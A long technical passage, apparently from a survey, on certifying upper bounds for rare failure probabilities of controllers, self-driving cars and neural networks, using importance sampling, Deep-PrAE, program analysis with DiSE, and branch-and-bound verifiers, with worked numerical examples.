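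Suppose that the state is a single number x, which starts at 0, and that a run fails if x reaches 1 or −1 within 100 steps. At each step, the network's action would move the system from x to g(x), but a normal disturbance with standard deviation 0.05 is added. Suppose also that verification software proves that

|g(x)| ≤ 0.9·|x|

for every x between −1 and 1. In other words, without the disturbance, the controller would always bring the state at least 10% closer to zero. With t steps left, a suitable function is

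v(x, t) = 0.9^(−t) · exp(38·(x² − 1)).

It is at least 1 whenever x is at or beyond either limit. To check the average, let x′ be the next state. For a normal disturbance, the average of exp(38x′²) is exactly

(1/0.9) · exp(38·g(x)²/0.81),

which is at most exp(38x²)/0.9 because |g(x)| ≤ 0.9·|x|. The factor 1/0.9 cancels when t falls by one, so v does not rise on average.

At the start, v is 0.9^(−100)·e^(−38), or about 1.2×10⁻¹². This is an upper bound on both p and the weight of every failure. The weights differ because runs fail at different times and exceed the limit by different amounts, but a bound for weights between 0 and B still applies. The steered simulation draws the next state from a normal distribution with mean g(x)/0.81 and standard deviation 0.056, so it runs the network only once per step.

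If the software could prove only that the state moves 5% closer to zero, the same construction would give a much higher limit, B = 5.7×10⁻⁷. A million steered runs without a failure would then reduce the upper bound to 1.7×10⁻¹².

A real controller may not satisfy such a simple inequality. The pendulum's state includes both angle and speed, and a motor with limited torque cannot always pull the pendulum back once it is leaning far enough and moving outwards. In those states v must be close to 1, and the tester has to prove that the system rarely enters them. Checking the condition at millions of sampled states would not prove that it holds everywhere, because the network could behave differently at states that were not sampled.

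## Automated driving: sampling from a set proved to contain every failure

A tester can draw conclusions about untested conditions by making an assumption about the shape of the failure set. One such assumption is that harsher conditions are never safer than milder ones. Under this assumption, a self-driving car that avoids a crash when the car in front brakes hard also avoids one whenever that car brakes more gently throughout, so a single simulation proves infinitely many conditions safe. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) built a test method called Deep-PrAE on this assumption in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. The first version dates from 2020, and the journal *Operations Research* later published the full paper.

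The method's first stage runs the driving system and uses the results to construct a set G that contains the whole failure set F. The failure probability p therefore can't exceed P(G), the probability of G in normal use. The second stage estimates P(G) by importance sampling. It needs no further runs of the driving system, because it only has to check whether each sampled point lies in G.

### How safe runs rule out a region

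Arief and colleagues call the assumption orthogonal monotonicity. A list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), describes each condition, with larger numbers meaning harsher conditions. The failure set is orthogonally monotone if, whenever x fails, every condition at least as harsh in all coordinates also fails. Equivalently, whenever x is safe, every condition at least as mild in all coordinates is also safe.

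With two disturbances, G is a region of a plane with one disturbance on each axis. If a run at the point (5, 3) is safe, everything below and to the left of that point is also safe. Safe runs at (4, 4) and (3, 5) each rule out another such region, and together the three regions have a boundary like a descending staircase. G is everything above and to the right of the staircase.

If the disturbances are independent standard normal variables, P(G) is 6.6×10⁻⁷, so the three safe runs prove that p is at most 6.6×10⁻⁷. Under that assumption, the bound is certain because it doesn't depend on chance. Ordinary testing would need about 4.6 million runs without a failure to establish the same bound at 95% confidence.

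The limit for black-box systems does not apply here. Its proof places failures in a region that the runs miss, but under monotonicity such a region must extend outwards without end, so it cannot lie below the staircase. It could still fill all of G, because a system that fails everywhere in G would have passed the same three runs. Those runs therefore cannot support a smaller bound.

Failed runs give a lower bound in the same way. If the system fails at (5.1, 0), it fails everywhere above and to the right of that point, so p is at least 8.5×10⁻⁸. The tester can see from the gap between the two bounds how much more precision further runs could bring.

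### From the staircase to a proposal

With many disturbances, P(G) is too hard to calculate directly, so Deep-PrAE estimates it by sampling around the dominating points of G. In the drawing these are the inner corners of the staircase, (4, 3) and (3, 4), and the points where G meets the axes, (5, 0) and (0, 5). All four are 5 units from the centre. The proposal Q is an equal mixture of four normal distributions, one centred on each point.

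This choice also gives a proven weight limit. For a standard normal P and m equally weighted dominating points a₁, …, a_m, the weight is

w(x) = 1 / [ (1/m) · Σ exp(aⱼ·x − |aⱼ|²/2) ].

By the definition of dominating points, every x in G satisfies aⱼ·x ≥ |aⱼ|² for at least one j. Keeping only that term of the sum shows that

w(x) ≤ m · exp(−|aⱼ|²/2).

In the drawing, every weight in G is at most B = 4·e^(−12.5), or about 1.5×10⁻⁵. This bound follows from the shape of G, whereas proving a bound this far below 1 for the tandem queues required a second Markov chain.

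A staircase built from thousands of safe runs in many dimensions has thousands of corners. Each one adds a component to the mixture, which raises the weight limit and makes the estimate less precise. Deep-PrAE therefore replaces the staircase with a smoother boundary:

1. Collect runs near the failure boundary, using any search method, and record which ones fail.
2. Train a small neural network to predict failure from the condition x.
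3. Adjust the network's decision threshold until every point it classifies as safe lies below the staircase.
4. Define G as all the points that the network classifies as failures.

The bound is valid even if the network is inaccurate, because the adjustment in step 3 ensures that G contains everything above the staircase. An inaccurate network only makes G larger. Because the network is made of straight-line pieces, a solver can check step 3 exactly. The same kind of solver finds the dominating points one at a time. In the driving experiment below, smoothing reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42.

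The search must continue until the dominating points cover all of G. If it stops early, part of G has no component near it, and the second stage may underestimate P(G) without warning.

### What the efficiency certificate guarantees

Arief and colleagues proved that Deep-PrAE has what they call a relaxed efficiency certificate. An estimate p̂ has this property if

probability that p̂ < (1 − ε)·p is at most δ

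for chosen values of ε and δ between 0 and 1, using a number of samples that grows no faster than some power of log(1/p). An ordinary efficiency certificate limits errors in both directions. The relaxed one limits only underestimates, so an estimate that is far too high can still meet it.

The derivation is short. If p̂ is below (1 − ε)·p, it is also below (1 − ε)·P(G), because P(G) is at least p. The mean of p̂ is P(G), so Chebyshev's inequality gives

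probability that p̂ < (1 − ε)·p ≤ (variance of Z) / (n · ε² · P(G)²),

where Z is now the weight if the sampled point lies in G and zero otherwise. The right-hand side is at most δ when n is at least

(variance of Z) / (δ · ε² · P(G)²).

If the proposal covers all the dominating points, then under some technical conditions the variance divided by P(G)² grows only as a power of log(1/P(G)). One condition in the 2021 paper is that G itself is orthogonally monotone. Using a trained network does not ensure this. If the condition fails, the efficiency guarantee no longer applies, but G still contains every failure.

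The certificate alone does not give a certified upper bound, because it allows p̂ to be below p by a fraction ε. The tester must therefore divide p̂ by 1 − ε. The required n also depends on the true variance, and a growth rate alone does not give a specific value.

The weight limit solves both problems. In the two-disturbance example, the mean of Z² is at most B·P(G), so the variance divided by P(G)² is at most 21.7. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 43,000 draws are enough to make p̂/0.9 a certified upper bound. The empirical Bernstein inequality is tighter and does not require knowing P(G) in advance. A million draws would typically give a 95% upper bound no higher than 6.7×10⁻⁷, almost the same as P(G). The draws take little compute because none of them involves simulating a car.

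Nearly all the remaining looseness comes from the first stage. The theorem allows any fixed number of first-stage runs, however small. With no runs, G would contain every condition and the bound would be 1, which is valid but uninformative.

The tester can tighten this bound by simulating the driving system at points sampled from P restricted to G. To get these samples, the tester draws points from the mixture, discards those outside G, and keeps each remaining point x with probability w(x)/B. In the drawing, about one in 23 points from the mixture is kept. If P(G) were ten times p, about 100 of 1,000 simulations at the kept points would fail. Multiplying P(G) by the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate would then give an upper bound only about 17% above p.

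Arief and colleagues tested a related variant that keeps the Deep-PrAE proposal but uses the driving system instead of the network to decide whether each draw is a failure. They warn that this variant has no efficiency certificate and could underestimate p. But if G contains every failure, no failure can have a weight above B. The tester could then get a certified upper bound by adding the empirical Bernstein margin to the estimate.

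### Four experiments

Arief and colleagues compared Deep-PrAE with the cross-entropy method and with adaptive multilevel splitting, a form of importance splitting. Each figure for Deep-PrAE is an estimate of P(G) without an added confidence margin.

| Experiment | p | Samples | Deep-PrAE | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two disturbances | 4.1×10⁻²⁴ at one setting | 30,000 | above p at every setting | cross-entropy about 50% too low, splitting 30–40% too low |
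| Leaving a five-dimensional ball | 1.2×10⁻⁸ at one setting | varied | above p | cross-entropy too low |
| Ten-step random walk | about 4×10⁻⁵ | 30,000 | up to 2.5 times p | ordinary sampling only |
| Car following, 15 disturbances | no reference value | 10,000 | above its own lower bound | cross-entropy and splitting probably too low |

The two-disturbance experiment used 10,000 samples to run the system and another 20,000 only to check membership in G. The cross-entropy method used a single normal distribution and found one of the two dominating points. Its apparent relative error was mostly below 5%, but its estimates were only about half of p. Deep-PrAE used the same one-sided samples for its first stage and still produced estimates above p, because it used the safe runs to rule out regions. With two normal distributions, the cross-entropy method was also accurate.

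At the rarest setting, the Deep-PrAE estimate had a relative error of about 40%. An estimate this noisy could easily fall well below P(G), so the fact that it exceeded p in one experiment does not show that it is a reliable upper bound. More draws in the second stage would fix this with little extra computation.

The ball experiment has infinitely many dominating points because every point on the surface is equally likely. Networks with 10, 15 and 20 hidden units led to 49, 80 and 153 dominating points, and the larger networks gave estimates closer to p. Cross-entropy proposals with 25, 50 or 75 normal components all underestimated p, even though their apparent relative errors were small above 20,000 samples.

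Monotonicity holds exactly for the random walk, because the event is that the walk rises above a given level, and increasing any step can only make the walk higher. But the improvement over ordinary testing is modest at this value of p. Out of 30,000 ordinary runs, typically one would fail, and the Clopper–Pearson bound would then be about 3.6 times p.

In the driving experiment, an automated car follows a human-driven one for 60 seconds. Every four seconds the lead car changes its acceleration at random, which gives 15 normally distributed disturbances. A run fails if the gap between the cars falls below zero. The automated car's controller uses no neural network, only the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets the car's acceleration from the gap and the two speeds.

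Ordinary testing produced no crashes at any setting. Splitting and cross-entropy with one normal distribution gave stable estimates, but two other methods gave higher ones even though they could also underestimate p, so Arief and colleagues concluded that the stable estimates were too low. They also say that about 1,000 simulations, taking 400 seconds, would be enough to check whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸ with a relative error of about 1%, compared with 3.7 months for ordinary testing. That error applies to the estimate of P(G), and without a reference value for p it is unclear how far P(G) exceeds p.

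### When harsher conditions are safer

To check monotonicity, Arief and colleagues plotted crashes and safe runs for pairs of the first five disturbances while holding the other 13 fixed. The crash regions looked monotone in every plot. But the plots could miss violations, because five disturbances form only 10 of the 105 possible pairs and a violation can depend on more than two disturbances at once. The paper describes the driving task as close to monotone.

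The following sequence breaks the assumption. At one setting in the experiment, the automated car can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared and aims for a gap of 2 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.5 seconds. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and the lead car brakes to a stop at 4 metres per second squared. The lead car stops after 50 metres, but the automated car needs 100. The gap is only about 32 metres, so they collide.

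Suppose instead that the lead car first slows gently to 10 metres per second and later brakes to a stop in the same way. It then stops in 12.5 metres and the automated car needs 25, so a gap of 17 metres is enough if the automated car brakes almost immediately. This second sequence has more braking early on and the same braking later, so it is at least as harsh in every coordinate, but it is the safe one of the two. Inferring from a safe run of the second sequence that the first is also safe would be wrong.

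Such errors can make the bound far too low. In the two-disturbance example, suppose a neural driver misreads its sensors and crashes whenever the first disturbance is between 2.00 and 2.01. This band alone has a probability of 5.3×10⁻⁴, about 800 times the bound of 6.6×10⁻⁷. The band lies mostly below the staircase, and the first stage concentrates its runs near the boundary, so those runs would probably miss the band. More draws in the second stage could not reveal the error, because that stage never runs the driver.

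The monotonicity assumption is more plausible when each disturbance pushes a system in one direction and the controller cannot turn an early push into a later advantage. A designer can also build a network whose braking command never weakens as the danger increases, for example by allowing only nonnegative weights and nondecreasing activation functions. But the car-following calculation shows that such a network doesn't guarantee monotonicity, because even when the controller responds sensibly at every moment, the outcome can still depend on speed in a way that violates the assumption.

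A tester can look for violations of monotonicity in existing runs by checking whether any failed run was milder in every coordinate than a safe one. But few pairs of runs are comparable in 15 dimensions. If the coordinates were independent, one run would be harsher than the other in every coordinate in only about 3,000 of the 50 million pairs among 10,000 runs. The tester could also run the driver on ordinary conditions below the staircase. A million such runs without a failure would limit the probability of violations to 3×10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, but this is the same black-box limit that assuming monotonicity was meant to remove.

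### Why the bound loosens in many dimensions

Even when monotonicity holds, each safe run rules out less as the number of disturbances grows. Suppose that d independent standard normal disturbances cause a failure when their sum divided by √d reaches 6. This failure set is monotone, and p is about 10⁻⁹ for every d.

One run just below the failure boundary, with all the disturbances equal, proves much less with 15 disturbances than with two. With two, each disturbance is about 4.2, and the run proves that p is at most 2.2×10⁻⁵. With 15, each is only about 1.5, and conditions at least that mild in every coordinate make up just 39% of normal use, so the run leaves the other 61% unproved.

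*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, the conference version of the paper, includes a theorem about this looseness. Suppose the first stage draws n points uniformly from a cube with sides of length 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the staircase rules out every safe point that stays safe when all its coordinates increase by

t = 3 · ( (ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n )^(1/d).

For t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 11,000 runs in two dimensions and about 8×10²³ in 15. With 10,000 runs in 15 dimensions, t is 1.9, which is larger than the cube, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The theorem gives a sufficient number of runs, and a well-targeted search may need fewer.

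*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) confirms that the method becomes much more conservative as the dimension increases. As a remedy, it proposes collecting the first-stage runs in batches. After each batch, the algorithm constructs a preliminary G, finds its dominating points, and runs the system near them. Safe results there remove the most probable parts of G. The paper reports that this significantly reduces the overestimate.

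### Deep Importance Sampling and traffic signs

A bound ten times too high may not help engineers rank several designs. Arief, Cen and colleagues changed the method to estimate p itself in *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*. They still train a network to predict failures and centre the proposal on its dominating points, but they leave the decision threshold unadjusted and run the tested system on every draw in the second stage.

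They evaluated MicronNet, a neural network that recognizes traffic signs. They added independent normal noise to all 1,024 pixel values of each 32-by-32 image. The table compares the two methods with ordinary sampling.

| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.3 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability from ordinary runs | 8.6×10⁻⁴ | 2.0×10⁻⁶ |
| Deep-PrAE estimate divided by that value | 10.0 | 14.3 |
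| Deep Importance Sampling estimate divided by that value | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| Reported ordinary runs for 10% relative error | 90,239 | 18.2 million |
| Reported Deep Importance Sampling runs for 10% relative error | 44,204 | 418,983 |

The new estimates are much closer to the reference values, but one is below its reference value. The network's predicted failure region no longer has to contain every failure, so a failure outside it can have a very large weight and almost no chance of being sampled. Arief, Cen and colleagues acknowledge that the method's correctness certificate is "much weaker" than Deep-PrAE's.

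The reference value for the lower noise level is also uncertain, because at p = 2.0×10⁻⁶, 18.2 million ordinary runs contain only about 36 failures, which gives a standard error of about 17%. The close agreement at that level is therefore partly luck. The same runs would give a 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 2.6×10⁻⁶, about a tenth of the Deep-PrAE figure.

The Deep-PrAE figures for traffic signs are not proven bounds either. Monotonicity has no obvious meaning for pixel noise, since brightening a pixel may help or hinder recognition depending on the sign. The set of dominating points was also incomplete, as finding the first 100 took 72 hours and there were far more.

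### Counting the surrogate's own error

Another way to rule out regions is to use a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. Dietrich and colleagues used a Gaussian process only to choose a proposal. Auffray, Barbillon and Marin (2014), in *Bounding rare event probabilities in computer experiments*, used Gaussian process prediction, which engineers call Kriging, as part of the upper bound and included its prediction error in the calculation. Their main application was bounding the probability that a load released from an aircraft would hit the aircraft.

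The basic reasoning needs only Markov's inequality. After some simulator runs, the Kriging model gives each untested condition x a probability r(x) of failure. Let M be the average of r(x) over normal use. If the model is right, M is the expected value of the unknown p, and the chance that p exceeds M/δ is at most δ.

Dividing by δ makes this bound loose where failures are likely, so a tester can use it only where they are not. Let G be the region where r(x) is not negligible. The tester runs the real simulator on fresh draws from P restricted to G, computes a Clopper–Pearson bound U_G, and applies Markov's inequality to the rest:

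p ≤ P(G)·U_G + M_rest/δ′,

where M_rest is the part of M that comes from outside G, and δ′ is that term's share of the permitted error.

Suppose that P(G) is 1 in 1,000, that 1,000 runs inside G produce no failures, and that M_rest is 10⁻⁹. With an error probability of 2.5% for each term, the bound is 3.7×10⁻⁶ + 4×10⁻⁸. Ordinary testing would need about 800,000 failure-free runs for a similar bound at 95% confidence.

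This approach does not require monotonicity, but the simulator's response must vary as the Gaussian process assumes, usually smoothly. The confidence level is an average over the response functions possible under the model, weighted by their probability. It does not hold separately for every failure set, which a certified upper bound requires. If a neural driver fails in a narrow band between two tested points, r(x) could be very small there, and neither term would then account for the band.

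### Efficient estimates without an upper bound

Some newer methods come with proofs that their relative error is small. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) moves from normal conditions to failures through a series of intermediate distributions, each concentrated more heavily on dangerous conditions. The method estimates the ratio between each distribution and the next, and multiplies the ratios. It uses gradients to direct the search towards danger, and neural networks to reshape neighbouring distributions so that they overlap more.

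The method can need far fewer simulations than ordinary testing. Its guarantee is about the relative error as the number of samples grows, and depends on the samples representing each intermediate distribution well. If the samples never enter a separate failure region, the ratios omit it and the estimate is too low.

Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026), in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, proved an error bound for a finite number of samples in many dimensions. The bound applies when P is a normal distribution, and the tester must find the single most likely failure and the curvature of the failure boundary there. One component of the proposal samples just beyond a curved approximation of the boundary, and the other samples on the near side in case some failures lie there.

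If a share v of the draws comes from the far component, the mean squared relative error is at most roughly

(1/n) · ( 1/v − 1 + e₁/v + e₂/(1 − v) ).

Here e₁ and e₂ measure how much the real boundary and distribution differ from the approximation. The bound applies only to campaigns in which every draw lands near the most likely failure, which happens with high probability. If both errors are negligible and v = 0.5, 100 draws are enough to estimate p to within about 10%.

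To turn this into a certified upper bound, the tester would need numerical limits on e₁, e₂ and the constants that the theorem leaves unspecified, as well as knowledge that almost all the failure probability lies near one point. In the earlier Gaussian example, with failures at or below −3.5 and at or above 4, the most likely failure is −3.5. A proposal built at that point with v = 0.5 would reach the other region about twice in a trillion draws, so the estimate would almost always be about 12% too low.

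## Program analysis: proving most inputs safe and sampling the rest

A program's source code shows which inputs follow the same path through it, so software can prove whole groups of inputs safe without the monotonicity assumption behind Deep-PrAE. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar combine such proofs with sampling in a tool called DiSE. DiSE calculates an interval for how often a program meets a given condition, such as failing, when its inputs follow a known distribution P.

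DiSE starts with all the inputs in one region and works through a cycle:

1. Run the program on inputs drawn from a region and record the branches it takes.
2. Split the region at one of those branches, for example into x < 50 and x ≥ 50.
3. Ask a solver, which is software that decides whether any input satisfies a logical formula, to settle each part.
4. Keep sampling inside the parts that the solver cannot settle.

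To classify a region as safe, the solver must prove that every input in it takes the same path as the sampled runs and that this path always ends safely. At each stage, DiSE chooses whether to do more runs or make another split by comparing how much each would narrow the interval relative to the computation it requires.

### One solver call for 99.43% of the inputs

Ray and Thakkar illustrate the method with a simplified safety monitor. Its input x is a positive whole number, and each value is 10% less likely than the one before. The monitor is always safe when x is below 50. When x is 50 or more, it fails if x meets a complicated arithmetic condition that the solver cannot analyse.

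Only about one ordinary run in 175 has an x of 50 or more, so most ordinary runs provide no information about the fault. DiSE's first runs land almost entirely below 50, and a single solver call then proves that whole region safe. Its probability follows from the formula for P:

1 − 0.9⁴⁹ = 0.9943.

The failure probability p is therefore at most 0.0057. Suppose the tester wants to estimate p to within 0.001. DiSE now samples only inputs with x ≥ 50, and it needs to estimate the failure rate among them to within 0.001/0.0057, or about 17 percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 60 runs are enough at 95% confidence. Ordinary testing would need 1.8 million runs by the same inequality, or up to about 22,000 by a method that accounts for the low failure rate.

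As in the earlier example of a controller proved safe out to 3.6 standard deviations, every sample from the unsettled remainder has a weight equal to the remainder's probability, m. If none of n runs fails, the certified upper bound is therefore

U = m(1 − δ^(1/n)).

A thousand clean runs in the monitor's remainder give a bound of 1.7×10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence. Ordinary testing would need about 175,000 clean runs for the same bound.

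For this monitor, trying the inputs one by one works even better. The program is deterministic, so one run shows whether an input is safe. Running it on every x from 50 to 197 takes 148 runs. If all of them are safe, p is at most the probability that x exceeds 197, which is 9.7×10⁻¹⁰. Sampling is needed when too many inputs remain to try individually, as is usually the case when a program has several input variables.

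### Three invariants and the coverage theorem

Ray and Thakkar prove that the interval is valid if the method meets three conditions, which they call invariants:

- Mass conservation: the probabilities assigned to the regions add up to 1, and their total error is at most a known amount β.
- Closure soundness: if the method settles a region as safe or failing, every input in the region has that result.
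- Anytime validity: the interval for the failure rate in each sampled region holds at all sample sizes at once, with an error probability of at most δ/K. Here K is a limit on the number of regions, fixed in advance.

DiSE meets the third condition with a confidence sequence from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. The coverage theorem then states that, whenever the procedure stops,

|estimate − p| ≤ ε_stat + W_open + β

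with probability at least 1 − δ. The statistical part, ε_stat, adds up each sampled region's probability multiplied by the half-width of its interval. The unresolved part, W_open, is the total probability of the regions that are neither settled nor sampled.

The proof considers each kind of region separately. In settled regions, the only error is in their probabilities, which β covers. The intervals for the sampled regions all hold at the same time with probability at least 1 − δ, because there are at most K of them. The failure rate in an unsampled region could be anything from 0 to 1, so the error there is at most the region's probability.

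As with learned proposals, the safest course is to draw fresh samples after each split, because the earlier runs influenced where the split fell.

Adding up separate intervals gives a much looser bound when the target is very small. Suppose the remainder consists of 100 equally likely regions, and a million runs split equally among them produce no failures. Each region has only 10,000 runs and a hundredth of the permitted error probability, so the total bound is 7.6×10⁻⁴·m. A tester who finishes settling regions before drawing all million runs from the whole remainder gets 3.0×10⁻⁶·m, about 250 times lower.

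### What the experiments showed

In one experiment, DiSE and plain sampling had to decide whether the probability of a load of at least 5,000 was above or below a threshold. The true value was 0.00668. DiSE needed about 520 samples, even as the gap between the threshold and the true value shrank by five orders of magnitude. When the gap was 0.0005 or less, plain sampling was still undecided after 200,000 samples. DiSE's sample count probably stayed constant because the program only compares one number with a limit. Once the solver has settled both sides of the comparison, P gives the exact answer.

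A second experiment varied the probability and required a half-width of 0.005. DiSE needed a roughly constant number of samples for probabilities between 0.0005 and 0.002, but plain sampling was more efficient above about 1%, where the solver's work no longer saved enough sampling to justify it. The required half-width is larger than the small probabilities tested, and about 300 ordinary runs without a failure already give an upper bound of 0.01, so this experiment is weak evidence about bounds near 10⁻⁹.

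Ray and Thakkar also tested 126 programs from a software-verification competition, with a budget of 2,000 runs each.

| Method | Median half-width | Programs with an exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Program analysis only | 0.043 | 51 |
| DiSE | 0.0030 | 59 |

DiSE did better than sampling on 64 programs and worse on 62. The comparison slightly favours sampling because the sampling intervals only had to hold at a sample size fixed in advance. The competition supplies no input distributions, so Ray and Thakkar gave each input 100 possible values and made smaller values more likely. A program with one such input has only 100 cases, which 2,000 runs could easily cover.

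They left out 475 other programs. Of these, 158 used features that DiSE cannot analyse, including floating-point numbers, and 147 exceeded the time limit. Neural networks normally use floating-point arithmetic, so a neural controller needs a different kind of solver.

### Where an importance-sampling estimator fits

DiSE can exactly calculate the probability of a box-shaped region and draw inputs directly from it. A branch that compares two inputs, such as x < y, creates a region that is not a box. If that region is also too large to enumerate, the tester can estimate its probability by drawing inputs from a proposal distribution inside it and weighting the results. The tester could also use importance sampling to estimate the failure rate within a region.

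Both estimates need a finite-sample bound that holds at any stopping time, such as an empirical Bernstein confidence sequence for weights with a known upper limit. None of the experiments used this option.

The theorem adds the error in the regions' probabilities directly to the result, which is too costly for a target of 10⁻⁹. A product works better when only the remainder can fail. Suppose the tester estimates its probability as 2.5×10⁻⁴, with an upper margin of 10⁻⁵, and a million runs inside it are clean. Allowing an error probability of 2.5% for each part gives

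p ≤ (2.5×10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁵) × 3.7×10⁻⁶ = 9.6×10⁻¹⁰.

Adding the margin instead would give a bound above 10⁻⁵.

### Neural-network verifiers in place of the solver

A neural-network verifier takes a box of inputs and calculates lower and upper limits on every neuron's value, layer by layer. If the output limits prove the whole box safe, the verifier is finished with that box. If they are inconclusive, it splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part, a procedure called branch and bound.

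Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, add up the probabilities of the settled boxes to get lower and upper bounds on the failure probability. These bounds hold with certainty, apart from possible rounding errors in the software. Their method, PV, works first on the unsettled boxes with the highest probability. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of five-input networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One robustness study took an average of 21 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

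The choice of splits matters because boxes that cross the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs stay unsettled. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) samples points near this boundary and fits a regression tree to them. The tree divides the inputs into boxes that follow the boundary more closely, which made the method up to ten times faster than basic branch and bound. For normally distributed inputs, the method starts from a finite box that contains, for example, more than 99.999% of the probability. Inputs outside that box remain unproved, but a tester can sample them along with the rest of the unproved inputs.

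*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing the safe inputs exactly is #P-hard. This is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large logic puzzle, so no method is likely to be fast for every network. A partial answer is enough, since any inputs it leaves unsettled only enlarge the set left to sample.

Splitting boxes becomes impractical with many inputs. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on neurons instead. Many networks use neurons that output zero for negative values and pass positive values unchanged, so fixing the sign of a neuron's input makes the neuron linear. The table shows how often each method could determine within two minutes whether a network would give an acceptable output with at least 95% probability under random noise.

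| Networks | Inputs | Splitting inputs (PV) | Splitting neurons (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Control tasks | 2–5 | 92% | 100% |
| Digit recognition, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 33% | 100% |
| Digit recognition, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 57% |

Regions defined by neurons are not boxes, so their probabilities are harder to calculate. Wang and Tsiotras estimated them by random sampling, so their results hold with high confidence but not certainty. Another approach approximates the set of inputs that meet a requirement. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extended it to image-recognition networks.

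Some faster methods do not prove that their regions are safe. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) uses random forests to find regions that, with high confidence, are almost entirely safe. Such regions do not meet DiSE's closure condition. If one in 10,000 inputs in the "safe" regions could still fail, no amount of sampling outside them could bring the certified bound much below 10⁻⁴.

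### How much a verifier has to settle

The table shows the upper bound at 95% confidence after a million clean runs in the remainder, and how many clean runs it would take to reach a bound of 10⁻⁹.

| Probability proved safe | Bound from a million clean runs | Clean runs needed for 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0×10⁻⁶ | 3 billion |
| 95% | 1.5×10⁻⁷ | 150 million |
| 99.43% | 1.7×10⁻⁸ | 17 million |
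| 99.967% | 1.0×10⁻⁹ | 1 million |
| 99.999% | 3.0×10⁻¹¹ | 30,000 |

The 99.967% row corresponds to the earlier requirement of 2,999 in every 3,000 conditions, which is far above the 95% threshold in Wang and Tsiotras's experiments. Those experiments and the ACAS Xu study also concern a single output of the network, whereas a closed-loop controller produces one at every time step.

### Errors that grow over time steps

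Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1 and the controller moves it 10% closer to zero at each step. The next state is x − 0.1x, which lies between −0.9 and 0.9. A verifier that analyses the controller separately uses only the ranges of x (−1 to 1) and the correction (−0.1 to 0.1), so it computes a range of −1.1 to 1.1 for the next state. After 50 steps, its range is 117 times as wide as at the start, although the real range has shrunk to 0.5% of its original width.

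Starting from smaller boxes compensates for this growth, but the number of boxes rises steeply with the number of state variables. Making every side 117 times shorter takes about 14,000 boxes for two variables and 190 million for four.

Verifiers can avoid much of this error by analysing the controller and the system together. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, do this with a tool called CLIPPER, which can split boxes at intermediate time steps as well as at the start. They tested it on 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 time steps. The requirement held in eight of these, and CLIPPER proved it in six. One of the six was an adaptive cruise control system with six state variables, for which the proof over 50 steps took half a second. None of the six tools in the comparison could verify a quadrotor with 12 state variables or a docking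 spacecraft with four.

CLIPPER still encloses the possible states in an axis-aligned box. If the real set of states rotates, the box must grow to contain the set's corners. For a square that turns by about 6 degrees per step, the sides of the box grow by about 10% each step. Analysing several steps together avoids some of this growth, but *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) identifies scalability as the main difficulty with that approach.

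Longer runs are possible when there are few state variables. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) analysed a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel camera image, and another, with layers of 400 and 300 neurons, controls the brakes for up to 238 steps. The only state variables are distance and speed. They divided the starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 equal cells.

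The verifier proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. The computation took 1,043 GPU-hours, nearly all of them on the 38% of cells that an earlier method had left undecided. With colour images, the verifier had proved 4,677 cells safe after 550 GPU-hours, and 1,825 cells were still undecided.

A cell with one crash may also contain safe starting states, so a tester would have to keep all 3,464 of these cells in the remainder. Most of them contain crashes more because of physics than bad control, since even at the car's maximum braking of 7.9 metres per second squared, a crash is unavoidable from about 32% of the grid. Whether the proof covers 99.967% of normal use therefore depends on how often the car starts braking too late. The proof applies to images from a generative model that stands in for the camera, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that rounding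 errors cannot affect it.

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) reverses the order, first drawing random starting states and then trying to prove the system safe from each one. This works even when the distribution of starting states is unknown. The black-box limit still applies, however, so a million successful proofs would give an upper bound of 3×10⁻⁶.

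### A budget with random disturbances

Random disturbances make the proof harder because each time step adds another random input. Consider again the system whose controller provably brings the state at least 10% closer to zero at every step, and which fails if the state reaches 1 or −1 within 100 steps. If no disturbance is larger than c, the distance from zero always stays below

c + 0.9c + 0.81c + … = 10c.

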